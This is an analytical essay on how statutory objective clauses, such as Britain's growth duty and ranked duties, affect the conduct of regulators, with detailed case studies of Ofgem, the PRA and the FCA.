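# How statutory objective clauses shape the behaviour of technology regulators

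## What an objective clause is and how it can change a decision

An objective clause is a provision in a law that states what a regulator must try to achieve. Britain's Food Standards Agency, for example, has to protect public health and the interests of consumers in relation to food. Some regulators have a single objective, and others have a long, unranked list. When legislators want a regulator to protect the public better or go easier on an industry, they often rewrite its objectives or add a new one.

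It is less clear whether an objective clause changes what a regulator does. The doubt matters most for enforcement (investigations, orders, fines and other action against a particular firm), because regulators usually have wide freedom to choose whom to pursue and how hard. Governments that set up bodies to oversee advanced AI face the same drafting choices as those that wrote the mandates of energy, aviation or financial regulators.

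A regulator's founding law may give it powers, functions, detailed rules and objectives. A power lets the regulator do something it otherwise could not, such as enter a factory or impose a fine. A function is a job the law assigns to it, such as licensing power stations. A detailed rule fixes an answer in advance, such as that boilers must be inspected every twelve months. An objective clause applies to the choices these leave open, such as which factory to visit first, or whether to warn a firm or fine it. Where the law leaves no choice, the objective has no effect. If a statute bars anyone with a fraud conviction from holding a licence, a duty to promote growth does not allow the regulator to give them one.

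### The drafting choices

The force of an objective clause depends largely on its verb. A regulator with a duty to "advance" an aim must act to bring it closer. A duty to "facilitate" the aim is weaker, because the regulator only has to make it easier for others to achieve. A regulator that must "have regard to" the aim has to consider it before deciding, but may then decide against it. Drafters can combine these verbs and add qualifiers. Since 2023 Britain's two main financial regulators have had to act, so far as "reasonably possible", in a way that advances an objective of facilitating competitiveness and growth. The qualifier means that they must make a reasonable attempt to advance the objective, even if they do not succeed.

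An objective clause can also rank a regulator's objectives. A primary objective prevails when it conflicts with others, and the regulator may advance a secondary objective only in ways that also serve the primary one. Windholz and Hodge argue in *Conceptualising Social and Economic Regulation* that the old division between "economic" regulators (of markets and prices) and "social" ones (of safety or the environment) no longer fits practice, because nearly all regulators pursue both kinds of value. On their account, the real difference between regulators is which kind comes first.

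Many laws do not rank a regulator's objectives. In *Time is money* (2026), the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee repeated a complaint it first made in 2024, that some regulators have too many duties, objectives and matters to have regard to, with no clear priority among them. In a March 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026), one member of the Lords said that Parliament keeps adding to the list, "and in particular have-regards", and admitted having helped cause the problem.

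Which functions a clause covers is the easiest drafting choice to overlook, but it may matter more for enforcement than the verb or the rank. The growth objective of the British financial regulators, for example, applies only to their general functions, which are making rules and setting general policy. It does not directly govern a decision to fine one bank.

### The British growth duty

Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* is a good example of a duty to have regard. Anyone who exercises a regulatory function that ministers have listed must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider the importance of acting only when needed and of acting proportionately. The duty took effect in March 2017. Ministers extended it in May 2024 to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, the regulators of communications, energy and water, and it now applies to 61 regulators.

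The government wanted to fix a weakness in an older code that already encouraged regulators to support business. Statutory duties overrode the code whenever the two conflicted. Some regulators also believed they could not consider growth at all, because their statutes did not mention it. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills promised in *Duty for Regulators to have regard to growth* (2015) that the new provision would put growth "on the same statutory footing as existing duties of protection".

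That was an overstatement, because a regulator must carry out its duties of protection but only has to consider growth. In its statutory guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), the Department for Business and Trade accepts that a regulator may consider growth and conclude that other duties take precedence, and asks it to record its reasons. The growth duty's clearest legal effect is to give permission. In the department's view, a regulator can rely on the duty to choose a more innovative or trade-friendly option that it would otherwise have discounted.

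Unlike the financial objective, the growth duty applies to some enforcement decisions. According to the explanatory notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015*, it covers decisions to investigate a firm, refer a case to prosecutors or start a civil claim. It does not cover bringing or conducting a prosecution, or conducting a civil case.

The guidance also lists enforcement measures that can be especially damaging to growth: those that stop a business from operating, financial penalties, and publicity that harms public confidence. Under the guidance, regulators should make allowance for the difficulties of start-ups, but the duty does not excuse firms from compliance. Still, if the duty has any effect on enforcement, it is likely to lead to fewer and milder measures. The 2015 assessment already mentioned possible savings in enforcement costs where regulators changed their policies to act only when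 needed.

### Four options, several ways to choose

Suppose a regulator must choose between four ways of licensing a new technology and can score each from 0 to 100 for safety and for growth. Real regulators seldom have such precise scores, but using them here makes it easy to see how the rank of each objective affects the choice.

| Option | Safety | Growth | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% weight on growth |
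|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 50.0 |
| B | 94 | 60 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| D | 60 | 100 | 80.0 | 84.0 |

A regulator that gives safety strict priority picks option A, which scores 95 on safety, over option B, which scores 94, even though B scores 40 points higher on growth. Under strict priority, a secondary objective affects the decision only when options tie on the primary one, and exact scores almost never tie.

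Safety scores are not exact, however. If the regulator cannot distinguish between scores within two points of each other, A and B tie on safety, and the regulator would choose B because it does better on growth. If the margin were 15 points, C would also tie with A, and the regulator would choose C on growth. The regulator's own technical staff usually judge how precise the safety estimates are, so they also decide, in effect, how much the secondary objective counts.

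A legislature could instead set a safety floor and have the regulator seek as much growth as possible above it. With a floor of 75, the regulator would have to reject option D and would choose C. The choice depends on the floor, since the regulator would choose B at 85 and D at 55. This rule excludes every option below the floor and gives no credit for extra safety above it. Technical standards are often written this way, though it is a strange way to value safety.

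Weighting gives different results again. With equal weights the regulator picks C, and with 60% of the weight on growth it narrowly picks D. B overtakes A once growth carries about 2.5% of the weight, C overtakes B at about 36%, and D overtakes C at about 57%. Changing "safety first" to "safety first, but weigh growth a little" is therefore enough to move the decision from A to B.

A duty to have regard to growth would let the regulator choose any of the four options that its other duties allow, provided it had considered growth.

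The conflict is real in some cases, although regulators often say it is imaginary. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) gives the example of mortgages, where looser affordability standards help more people to buy a home but raise the risk of repossession. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, told the Lords committee that growth was not in "some kind of zero-sum relationship" with his other responsibilities. That is sometimes right. If somebody devised an option with a safety score of 96 and a growth score of 60, it would beat A whether or not the law mentioned growth, and a clause could at most prompt officials to look for it.

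### When goals compete for effort

The example assumes that the regulator weighs every option fully. But officials also have to divide limited time between tasks, and the economic theory on this is fairly discouraging.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker with several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. The worker weighs the reward for a little more effort on each task against the burden of that effort. When the tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for the measurable task means the worker gives up more by spending time on the other, and so puts less effort into it. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may stop teaching what the tests do not measure. An employer can therefore do better by paying a flat wage than by paying a bonus for only the measurable tasks.

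Regulators have this mixture of tasks. They can count the days a licence application takes, but not the accidents that a careful refusal prevented. The government's guidance on the growth duty encourages regulators to consider time targets for approvals and to publish their performance against them, and the Lords committee wants a few clear metrics for each regulator. On this theory, such targets and metrics threaten safety work more than the legal rank of growth does.

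*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, 1999) considers officials who work hard to build a reputation for ability. Outsiders judge that ability from results. This is harder when an official has many tasks, and harder still when outsiders do not know which task the official was pursuing, since a poor result may mean only that the official was focused on another task. Effort then improves the official's reputation less, so the official works less hard. An agency with a vague or crowded mission may therefore do less work in total, which is worse than spreading the same work more thinly.

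This gives some support to the proposal in *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) for a system-wide review to simplify the duties of British regulators, though Kingman and Vadera are mainly concerned with the cost of regulation.

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applied similar reasoning to American agencies. He argued that agencies tend to neglect secondary goals, especially those that are hard to measure and interfere with the main one. This reasoning does not settle whether a safety regulator with a secondary duty to support growth would neglect that duty because it is secondary or pursue it because approval times are easy to count.

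### From the text to conduct

A clause does nothing until somebody acts on it, and the growth duty shows how uneven the possible routes are.

The most obvious route is judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully and rationally. It has rarely been used. The law firm Bates Wells describes a 2020 case, in which the housing provider Inclusion Housing challenged its regulator, as the only significant reported decision on section 108. The court held that the duty did not prevent necessary regulatory action. This is to be expected when the duty is only to consider growth, because a regulator that has recorded its reasoning about growth is hard to challenge.

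The growth duty seems to have added to regulators' internal procedures. In a National Audit Office survey, 71% of 56 regulators reported taking specific steps to implement it. Some had added growth to their impact assessments, and some had given it more prominence in decisions. The auditors did not check these reports. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, fears that regulators can describe decisions they would have made anyway as good for growth, so a stronger duty might produce little beyond more paperwork.

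Reporting could expose that, but there is little of it. Parliament legislated in 2016 for compulsory reports on the growth duty's effects, but ministers had not brought the requirement into force by May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* web page. When the department asked for voluntary reports that year, 18 regulators responded. The auditors found only four select committee hearings where anyone had mentioned the duty.

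In December 2024 the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to 17 regulators, asking each to propose five reforms to support growth. Such a letter is a ministerial steer, which states the government's priorities without changing the law. An objective clause can give a regulator legal cover to act on those priorities. Ministers told the Lords committee that a clearer growth duty would make choices in favour of growth more "legally defensible". Legal cover does not protect a regulator from political criticism, however. The committee observed that regulators are more likely to be blamed for a failure than praised for an investment, and it was unsure whether ministers wanted consumers to bear any more risk.

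The slowest way an objective clause can change decisions is through recruitment and training. Under the guidance, regulators should look for an understanding of business when they hire, and build it into induction and performance management. People hired for that understanding might make different decisions for decades without reading the statute. The early signs were modest. When the government surveyed regulators about the cost of the new duty, their median estimate was two hours of training per member of staff.

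### Why cause is hard to prove

If a regulator becomes gentler with firms after it acquires a growth duty, the duty may not be the cause. Ministers extended the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat on 21 May 2024. The next day the prime minister called a general election, which brought in a government that declared growth its "number one mission". That government sent its letter to regulators in December, held meetings between ministers and regulators in January 2025 and published an Action Plan with specific pledges in March. Ofgem told the National Audit Office that the duty contributed to its decision to accelerate £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. It may have, but no one can observe what Ofgem would have done under the same ministers without the duty.

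Changes in leadership and budget also make it hard to tell whether a new clause changed a regulator's conduct. The ministers who introduce the clause may appoint a new chief executive at the same time and for the same reasons, and staff cuts will reduce the number of investigations whatever the statute contains. Parliament also tends to rewrite an objective when it already wants different conduct, so one shift in political mood can produce both the clause and the conduct.

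The 2015 assessment forecast that the growth duty would bring business a net benefit of about £82 million a year. This figure is not evidence of the duty's effect, because it rested partly on an assumption that the duty would cut the time firms spent collecting data and preparing for inspections by 5%. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the official body that scrutinises such assessments, asked whether a duty to have regard would achieve more than the existing code, and whether the assumed change in behaviour could happen without a loss of safety. In its final opinion, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2016) noted that the government had disregarded replies from some regulators that the benefits would be limited. By then the assessment no longer included the large expected benefits.

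Ten years on, the National Audit Office found that most regulators were changing how they operate because of the growth duty, while the Lords committee wrote of its "limited impact". These findings can both be right, because a regulator can add a growth section to every impact assessment and still reach the same decisions. The National Audit Office could not conclude whether the duty had any material effect on growth itself, because the government did not have the data.

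Comparing regulators could help show whether the clause causes changes in their behaviour. Of the 17 regulators that received the December 2024 letter, 11 were under the growth duty, two had the financial regulators' secondary objective, and four had no formal growth duty. All 17 faced the same government. If the four changed as much as the others, that would be evidence against the clause being the cause, though four bodies with such different work make a small and mixed control group. Because the duty took effect at different times, a researcher could also take the change in enforcement at Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat after May 2024 and subtract the change over the same months at regulators that had been under the duty since 2017. This would remove anything that affected all of them equally, such as the election. It would not remove the effect of a new chief executive at one of them, and it requires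 consistent enforcement records and a reliable list of who was under the duty and when. In January 2026 the auditors reported that the department responsible for the duty had no definitive list.

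## Ofgem: an energy regulator with many ranked duties

The Office of Gas and Electricity Markets, or Ofgem, regulates the companies that produce, carry and sell gas and electricity in Great Britain. It licenses them, controls what the monopoly networks can charge, and can fine companies that break the rules. The growth duty is one recent addition to a long list of duties, most of which Parliament has ranked.

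The Gas Act 1986 and the Electricity Act 1989, which Parliament has amended many times, list Ofgem's duties. *How statutory duties shape the decision making of an economic regulator* (Harker and Reader, 2022) describes a hierarchy with three main levels.

| Level | What Ofgem must do |
|---|---|
| Principal objective | Protect the interests of existing and future consumers, including their interests in lower greenhouse gas emissions and secure supply |
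| Second level | Have regard to the need to meet all reasonable demand, to licensed companies' ability to finance their obligations, and to sustainable development |
| Third level | Promote efficiency, protect public safety and secure a diverse and viable long-term energy supply, while having regard to environmental effects |

Ofgem must also have regard to the interests of consumers who are disabled, chronically sick, of pensionable age, on low incomes or living in rural areas.

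A duty's rank does not always match the strength of its wording. At the third level, Ofgem must act in the way it considers "best calculated" to promote efficiency. That is stronger than a duty to have regard to something, but it gives way to every duty above it. Secure supply and the environment each appear at more than one level. Consumers' interests can also conflict within the principal objective. Spare generating capacity makes supply more secure but raises bills, so Ofgem still has to decide which interest to put first.

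These duties apply when Ofgem enforces licence conditions and imposes fines, but not when it enforces competition law.

### How the list grew

When the Thatcher government privatised gas and electricity in the 1980s, the regulators' primary duties were to ensure that companies met reasonable demand and could finance their activities. The electricity regulator also had a primary duty to promote competition, and Parliament extended this duty to the gas regulator in the 1990s. Protecting consumers on price and quality was a secondary duty. This arrangement lasted for over a decade, while competition grew and the regulators removed household price caps.

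The second phase began when Labour won the 1997 election. The Utilities Act 2000 made consumer protection the principal objective, to be pursued "wherever appropriate by promoting effective competition". It also replaced the individual regulators with a board and allowed ministers to issue guidance on social and environmental goals.

In the third phase, governments worried about climate change, rising prices and security of supply, and each new energy law added to Ofgem's duties. Parliament introduced the sustainable development duty in 2004. In 2008 it raised that duty's rank and added future consumers to the principal objective, although the 2000 Act had already defined consumers to include them. In 2010 it wrote emissions and security of supply into the objective and qualified the preference for competition.

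### What insiders said about using the duties

Harker and Reader interviewed 13 people, mostly current or former senior figures at the regulator, along with leading experts in energy regulation. They chose people whose combined experience covered all three phases, showed them a diagram of the growing list of duties, and asked open-ended questions about how these duties affected decisions. They sorted the answers by theme.

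The study records how insiders explain their own work, and people tend to remember their decisions as more principled than they were. The interviewees could amend their transcripts, and no current or former politician agreed to take part. Harker and Reader did not compare Ofgem's decisions before and after a duty changed, and the interviews mostly covered policy, with little on enforcement against particular firms.

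The principal objective came up constantly. One interviewee called it a "lodestone". Another said it was "absolutely front and centre all the time" and that people framed discussions around how a decision would affect it. A third thought the objective had changed little in practice, because protecting consumers had always included keeping companies solvent and supply secure.

The other duties mostly affected procedure. Papers for the board had sections on how a proposal affected specific duties, and lawyers worked alongside project teams. Before one expected court challenge, senior counsel drew up a "decision tree" showing how the duties related to each other and when the board had to consider each one. This became standard practice. In 2016 Ofgem also reduced its aims to five statements, called its Regulatory Stances, so staff could work day to day from something much shorter than the statute.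 They had to explain any proposal that departed from the Stances.

Decisions that came out differently because of a duty are harder to find. One interviewee recalled long discussions with barristers about whether the duty to promote energy efficiency stood on its own or had to make economic sense. They concluded that it needed an economic rationale and could not require "spending money for its own sake". The duty produced a lot of legal work, but the result was close to what an economic regulator would have wanted anyway. Another interviewee did not remember anyone agonising over the weight of each duty in the early decisions to open the market.

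The staff's beliefs about their proper role may matter more than the text of the statute. Although the law singles out vulnerable consumers, some interviewees strongly objected to deciding what was fair between one group of consumers and another. "I don't feel I have any moral or legal right to do that," one said. Harker and Reader see a significant gap between the mandate and what the regulatory community thinks economic regulation is for.

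Ofgem did become more willing to intervene. In February 2018 it capped prices for some vulnerable households, going further than the competition authority had recommended, and its chief executive apologised for not having acted sooner. But the duty to consider people on low incomes had covered all aspects of supply since 2000, so it cannot explain why Ofgem acted in 2018. Rising prices are a better explanation, and one interviewee said they had made vulnerable consumers more prominent.

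### Did demoting competition matter?

The 2010 amendment comes closest in this history to a test of whether changing Ofgem's duties changes its behaviour, because ministers wanted it to change Ofgem's priorities. It required Ofgem to consider, before promoting competition, whether another approach would protect consumers better. Ministers had in mind cases where competition would take too long to help.

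The interviewees who commented on the amendment thought it had made little difference to outcomes. One said it had merely added a "procedural step". Another pointed out that Ofgem had continued to favour competition and had rejected a general cap on household prices. They disagreed about why the amendment had made little difference. One argued that the old wording had never required competition wherever possible, only "wherever appropriate". Another thought Ofgem had already lost its early enthusiasm for competition, which left little for the amendment to change.

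The Competition and Markets Authority took the opposite view in 2016, after a long investigation of the energy market. It found that the amendment had made Ofgem's duties less clear and decisions against consumers' best interests more likely. Among other decisions, it criticised a limit on the number of tariffs, which it said had harmed competition. It recommended clarifying the duties, but the government did not do so.

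Neither account is neutral. Insiders have an interest in saying that they decided on the merits. Harker and Reader note that Ofgem's own concerns had prompted the authority's recommendation, and that blaming the duties helped Ofgem deflect criticism of its policies. The later history of price caps supports the insiders' account, at least on the size of the effect. Seven years after the amendment changed the balance of Ofgem's duties, its chief executive still told MPs that it could not impose a general cap without new legislation. Ofgem imposed one only after Parliament passed a law in 2018 ordering it to do so.

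### Threats, and duties without powers

Ministers could sometimes get what they wanted without changing the law. A former executive member of Ofgem's board said that if the government disliked what Ofgem was doing, "it would use the threat of changing your duties". A study of the statutes would miss this influence, because a successful threat leaves the law unchanged.

Several other interviewees saw the duties as a defence against ministers, and the argument over renewable energy in the 2000s shows how that could work. According to one of them, Ofgem held that its main obligation was to consumers, who mainly wanted low prices, and that paying for expensive renewables would conflict with this. Ministers did not want to be seen giving Ofgem orders, so they changed its duties through successive Energy Acts. The new wording did not require Ofgem to approve anything, but it weakened Ofgem's legal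 argument for refusing.

New duties often came without new powers. Ofgem had to consider sustainable development, for example, but could do only a limited amount about it. Staff disagreed over the duties to reduce emissions. Some accepted that Parliament could impose whatever duties it liked, while others wanted to resist being "set up to fail". A former senior member of the regulator thought legislators should first decide what powers a regulator needs, and then write duties to guide how it uses them.

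The Gas Act 1995 gave the regulator both a primary duty to promote competition and significant powers to split up British Gas, which then controlled several stages of the gas business. A duty can still be useful without powers. One interviewee gave an example of the regulator using its objectives to obtain greater powers.

Governments find it much easier to add duties than to remove them, because each one looks sensible by itself and removing it offends the people who care about it. One interviewee called the resulting list a "bloody great Christmas tree". The coalition government promised in 2011 to look for ways to simplify regulators' objectives, but Ofgem's list kept growing.

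### Why companies rarely win in court

A company that thinks a regulator has misread its duties can apply for judicial review, but British courts have made such challenges hard to win. In the South Yorkshire Transport case of 1993, the House of Lords held that when a statutory term has a range of possible meanings, a court should step in only if the meaning the public body chose was "so aberrant that it cannot be classed as rational".

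In the T-Mobile case of 2003, for example, mobile companies challenged a cap that the telecoms regulator and the Competition Commission had set on their charges for connecting calls to their customers. The companies relied on a duty concerning "reasonable demand", which they said meant maximising demand and therefore economic efficiency. They argued that they should recover more of their fixed costs from customers who were less sensitive to price, since a higher price would put fewer of them off, but the cap prevented this. The commission replied that it could also consider fairness.

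Mr Justice Moses rejected the idea that reasonable demand had "one particular meaning". Whether demand was reasonable depended on many factors, and he declined to define the term for every case. He also refused to read "best calculated" as putting efficiency above fairness.

The Welsh Water case of 2009 concerned the water regulator Ofwat, which had used its duty to promote effective competition to let new companies compete with the existing supplier. Ofwat thought it only had to show that consumers would be no worse off. Welsh Water argued that Ofwat also had to show that a new company would give its customers a better service. The court sided with Ofwat and said that an expert regulator had a "generous range" of ways to fulfil an objective.

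In both cases the company wanted the court to turn a broad phrase into a precise test, which would have meant making a policy choice that Parliament had left to the regulator. American courts have at times been stricter, but in Britain a regulator that can rationally explain its reading will usually win.

The threat of a challenge still affects how Ofgem prepares its decisions. One interviewee said that opponents would seize on any duty Ofgem had considered only implicitly, so the papers had to cover every duty. A longer list means more checking, but it may also weaken the courts' control, because a regulator with many duties can usually find one to support its decision. One interviewee thought that complexity had made Ofgem less accountable in law.

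### Changes since 2022

The Energy Act 2023 changed the principal objective again, replacing the mention of greenhouse gases with a reference to the government's legal duties to meet its carbon budgets and reach net zero emissions by 2050. Ofgem said it would have to apply the new wording and document this in its decisions. It had earlier dismissed the change as unnecessary, but the trade publication Utility Week reported that a senior Ofgem director later conceded it would "strengthen" the regulator's efforts to decarbonise the energy system.

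In its *Ofgem Review* (2026), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero counted roughly three times as many primary duties in 2023 as in 2000. It proposes to replace the hierarchy of duties with three equal principal objectives: protecting existing and future consumers, facilitating net zero and promoting economic growth. It would also remove the separate duty on competition.

The department argues that a single overriding objective has made it harder for Ofgem to plan for the long term, since keeping bills down now can delay investment and cost consumers more later. But the current objective already includes future consumers, who would bear those costs. If Ofgem neglected them, it did so despite the wording of its objective, and changing that wording might not help much.

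The department also points out that putting consumers first did not prevent serious harm. Thirty suppliers failed in the energy crisis of 2021–22. Ofgem later made suppliers provide £18.6 million in compensation and debt write-offs to 40,000 customers over the forced installation of prepayment meters. The point is a fair criticism of relying on an objective, but a weak argument for making consumer protection equal to growth. The package's new powers seem more likely to change enforcement. They would let Ofgem enforce consumer law without going to court, hold individual executives to account and limit bonuses at companies that break the rules.

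With three equal objectives, Ofgem would also lose the single objective that its staff found most useful for settling arguments. The department wants a Strategy and Policy Statement, in which ministers set out priorities and outcomes for energy policy, to guide the trade-offs instead. Ofgem could ask ministers for further guidance but would still make the final decision. In effect, ministers would do some of the ranking that Parliament now does in legislation.

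Earlier guidance gives little reason for confidence in this plan. One of Harker and Reader's interviewees remembered an earlier version as a "very, very long shopping list", and another said that ministers "hate being nailed down". Ministers gained the power to issue the statement in 2013 but had not used it when the study appeared. The department says the current statement is too broad.

In *King's Speech outlines three energy Bills due to be debated by MPs*, the End Fuel Poverty Coalition welcomed the stronger powers but wanted ministers to make clear that vulnerable households come first whenever Ofgem's duties conflict, a priority that equal objectives would not guarantee.

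The government introduced the *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) in November 2026. The coalition's summary, *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament* (2026), lists "a new consumer protection objective for Ofgem" among its measures, along with powers to ban bonuses and sanction bosses. MPs began the second reading debate on 2 December. Ofgem's existing hierarchy of duties remains in force while Parliament considers the bill.

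## The British financial regulators and their growth objective

Two British financial regulators have had a growth objective since 2023. Parliament made it secondary to their main objectives, whereas ministers now propose giving Ofgem a growth objective equal to its others. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of about 1,500 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

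Each regulator's primary objectives come before growth. The PRA must promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises and help protect insurance policyholders. The FCA must make sure that markets function well, which includes protecting consumers and the integrity of markets, and promoting competition that benefits consumers.

### How competitiveness left the law and came back

Until 2013 a single body, the Financial Services Authority, supervised both the financial soundness of firms and their conduct. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 it had to have regard to the desirability of maintaining Britain's competitive position. After the financial crisis of 2008, many politicians thought the authority had been too soft on banks. Parliament dropped the reference to competitiveness when it replaced the authority with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial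 Conduct Authority (FCA).

Before 2023, according to the Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach to the secondary competitiveness and growth objective* (2024), the PRA had to have regard to the sustainable growth of the British economy, and chancellors sent it letters asking it to have regard to competitiveness as well. In 2014 it also gained a secondary objective to facilitate effective competition, which means rivalry between firms for customers, whereas international competitiveness is about how attractive Britain is as a place to do business. In 2023 Parliament replaced the duty on sustainable growth with the secondary competitiveness and growth objective, which took effect on 29 August.

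The new objective applies when the two regulators write rules. Brexit had given them more rules to write, because they took over much of the rule-writing previously done in Brussels.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The wording is almost the same for both regulators. When they carry out their general functions, they must act in a way that advances the objective, subject to several qualifications.

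| Words in the clause | What they mean |
|---|---|
| "general functions" | The objective applies to making rules and setting general policy, but not to decisions about one firm |
| "so far as reasonably possible" | The regulator must pursue growth where it can, but not against its primary objectives or where that would be unreasonable |
| "facilitating" | The regulator helps to create the conditions for growth and does not have to produce it |
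| "subject to aligning with relevant international standards" | The regulator should not undercut global standards, such as the Basel rules on bank capital, though "aligning" leaves more room than "applying" would |
| "international competitiveness of the economy of the United Kingdom" | The benefit has to reach the British economy, so higher profits for banks are not enough |
| "growth in the medium to long term" | The regulator should not buy a short boom at the expense of later growth |

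The Bank's evaluators argue that the primary and secondary objectives are not "in tension" and that the PRA cannot trade one off against another, because the growth objective applies only when the PRA is already advancing its primary ones. This describes the law better than it describes the PRA's decisions. As in the example of the four licensing options, the weight of a secondary objective depends on how precisely officials can measure the primary one, and nobody can measure a bank's safety to within a point or two.

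Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, accepted in his foreword to the *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25* (2025) that in some cases "the push for growth may lead to greater risks".

The limit to general functions matters most for enforcement. Six weeks before the objective took effect, the FCA told firms in *Secondary international competitiveness and growth objective* (2023) that the objective would not apply to "individual firm or enforcement decisions". The PRA and the FCA also have a duty to co-ordinate their work, which refers to their objectives. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* (2023) amended that duty to exclude the secondary objectives whenever a regulator is using a function that is not a general one.

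The boundary is still easy to cross lawfully, because a policy on how to process applications or how closely to supervise small firms counts as a general function but shapes hundreds of decisions about individual firms. The evaluators accept this. They think the objective covers the efficiency of the PRA's overall approach to authorising firms but has no bearing on whether a particular firm should be authorised.

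### What the Bank found when it checked itself

In December 2023, four months after the objective took effect, the Bank's board asked its Independent Evaluation Office whether the PRA was "set up for success". The evaluators interviewed around 90 people inside and outside the Bank, including academics and people from regulated firms and other regulators. They also read internal papers, watched policy meetings, ran four focus groups and surveyed PRA staff, 270 of whom replied. The survey was open to all PRA staff, so those who replied were probably more interested in the objective than their colleagues. The office is part of the Bank, and a panel of senior Bank staff advised it throughout. Its report, published in July 2024, is polite but contains some awkward findings.

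The PRA had done the most work on the objective with its policy staff, who had mandatory training, a specialist support team, and a box for the secondary objectives on the template for committee papers. Most knew whom to ask about the objective. But some interviewees and survey respondents said that staff considered growth only when writing the paper, after they had designed the policy. The level of detail in the boxes also varied a lot. Ofgem's board papers have similar sections on its duties.

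Supervisors, who deal with particular banks and insurers, had received no mandatory or targeted training on the objective. The evaluators reported, without giving a figure, that a "considerable proportion" of the supervision and authorisation staff who answered the survey thought the objective applied beyond general functions, for example to decisions about one firm. Several supervisors said that firms had raised the objective with them.

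Parliament had excluded firm-specific decisions from the growth objective, yet many of the staff who make or prepare those decisions believed it applied to them. A supervisor with that belief might enforce the rules less strictly against a bank to support growth, and nobody outside the discussion would know. The evaluators did not check whether the belief had changed any decisions, so it may have had no effect, but they did warn of staff "over or under-applying" the objective.

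Their nine recommendations are in tension on this. They wanted the PRA to train supervisors in when not to consider the objective, but also to define a culture that supports growth in its daily dealings with firms. They suggested that it might write the relevant behaviours into staff members' personal objectives. A policy specialist could do both, but it is harder for a supervisor, whose daily work is almost entirely with particular firms.

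Many of the outsiders had heard the PRA promise a significant change in mindset and responsiveness, but had not yet seen one in its behaviour. Some did praise faster processing of applications and more open discussion of technical questions. The evidence ran only to May 2024, nine months after the objective took effect, and a major rule change takes longer than that.

The evaluators were also unimpressed by the PRA's measures of success. It had published a list of statistics with little guidance on what a good result would look like, and for many of them it was unclear whether a higher or lower number would be an improvement.

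### What the regulators say has changed

Both regulators can point to a long list of reforms. Several of the best known were under way before the objective existed.

The PRA names the abolition of the cap on bankers' bonuses among the decisions that the growth objective influenced. The cap, an EU rule, limited a bonus to the banker's salary, or to twice the salary if shareholders agreed. The regulators abolished it in October 2023. But Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, had announced its end in September 2022, and the regulators consulted on removing it that December, six months before Parliament passed the clause that created the objective.

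The rules for companies listed in London have a similar history. In July 2024 the FCA finalised simpler rules that let listed companies make most large deals without a shareholder vote. It reasonably presents this as support for growth, but its July 2023 statement had already included the listing reforms in the "existing work" that the objective would build on. The objective may have given the reforms higher priority or affected their details, but it did not start them.

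Approval times are a better candidate, because speeding up a process clearly falls within general functions and does little to compromise the primary objectives. In the year to March 2025, the FCA decided 99.1% of authorisation cases within the statutory deadline. It decided half of new firms' applications within just over four months and three-quarters within seven. For the following year, the FCA (2026) reported deciding 99.3% of cases within three months in one high-volume category involving fit-and-proper checks on individuals, up from 97.8%.

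Firms are less impressed by these figures. In a March 2026 debate (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2026), the Conservative peer Peter Lilley said that regulators got around their time limits by restarting the clock whenever they asked an applicant for more information. Sheila Noakes, who chairs the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, described a "disconnect" between the regulators' view of their performance and what firms experienced. Such problems are common when organisations are rewarded for the part of their work that is easy to count.

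The FCA has also cut the amount it asks firms to read and report. By mid-2025 it had withdrawn more than 100 pages of old guidance and 92 letters to chief executives that no longer reflected its priorities. The FCA (2026) announced that nine market reports had replaced another 43 letters. It has proposed ending data returns that affect 16,000 firms.

A more consequential change is that the FCA intends to supervise firms less intensively if they are "demonstrably seeking to do the right thing", and to concentrate on areas where harm is greatest. The growth objective can lawfully influence this policy because it is a general one, and the policy will determine how often the FCA looks at any one firm. If the FCA discovers fewer breaches as a result, it will have fewer cases to investigate. The objective could therefore affect enforcement years later, without anyone applying it to a case.

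The FCA could describe almost any policy as good for growth. Its framework lists seven "drivers of productivity", which include innovation and proportionate regulation but also trust, market stability and effective competition. The FCA counted its consumer duty, which sets higher standards for how firms treat retail customers, as a contribution to the growth objective because it expects customers to buy more from firms they trust. Dominic Johnson, a Conservative former investment minister, told the Lords that the same duty was "truly the worst of all" the burdens on firms.

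### The plan to name firms under investigation

In February 2024 the FCA proposed to announce more of its investigations and to name the firm whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. Its existing policy was to name firms only in exceptional circumstances. The growth objective applied to the proposal because setting a policy on when to name firms is a general function. It did not apply to the investigations themselves or to the decision to name a particular firm, which is firm-specific.

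Banks objected to the FCA's plan to announce investigations, reasonably arguing that an announcement could badly damage a firm that had done nothing wrong. According to the FCA's *Enforcement data* (2026), 42 of the 81 operations it closed in 2024/25 ended with no further action. Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, asked the FCA to reconsider. The Lords committee's first report heavily criticised the plan, according to the law firm Linklaters. The FCA dropped the plan in March 2025.

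The objective gave opponents an extra argument, but it probably did not decide the result. The complaint about fairness to innocent firms would have been just as strong under the old law, and the FCA would have faced the same opposition from the banks and the chancellor.

The FCA now publishes a bulletin on its enforcement work instead. According to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* (2026), the first issue covered 23 operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025.

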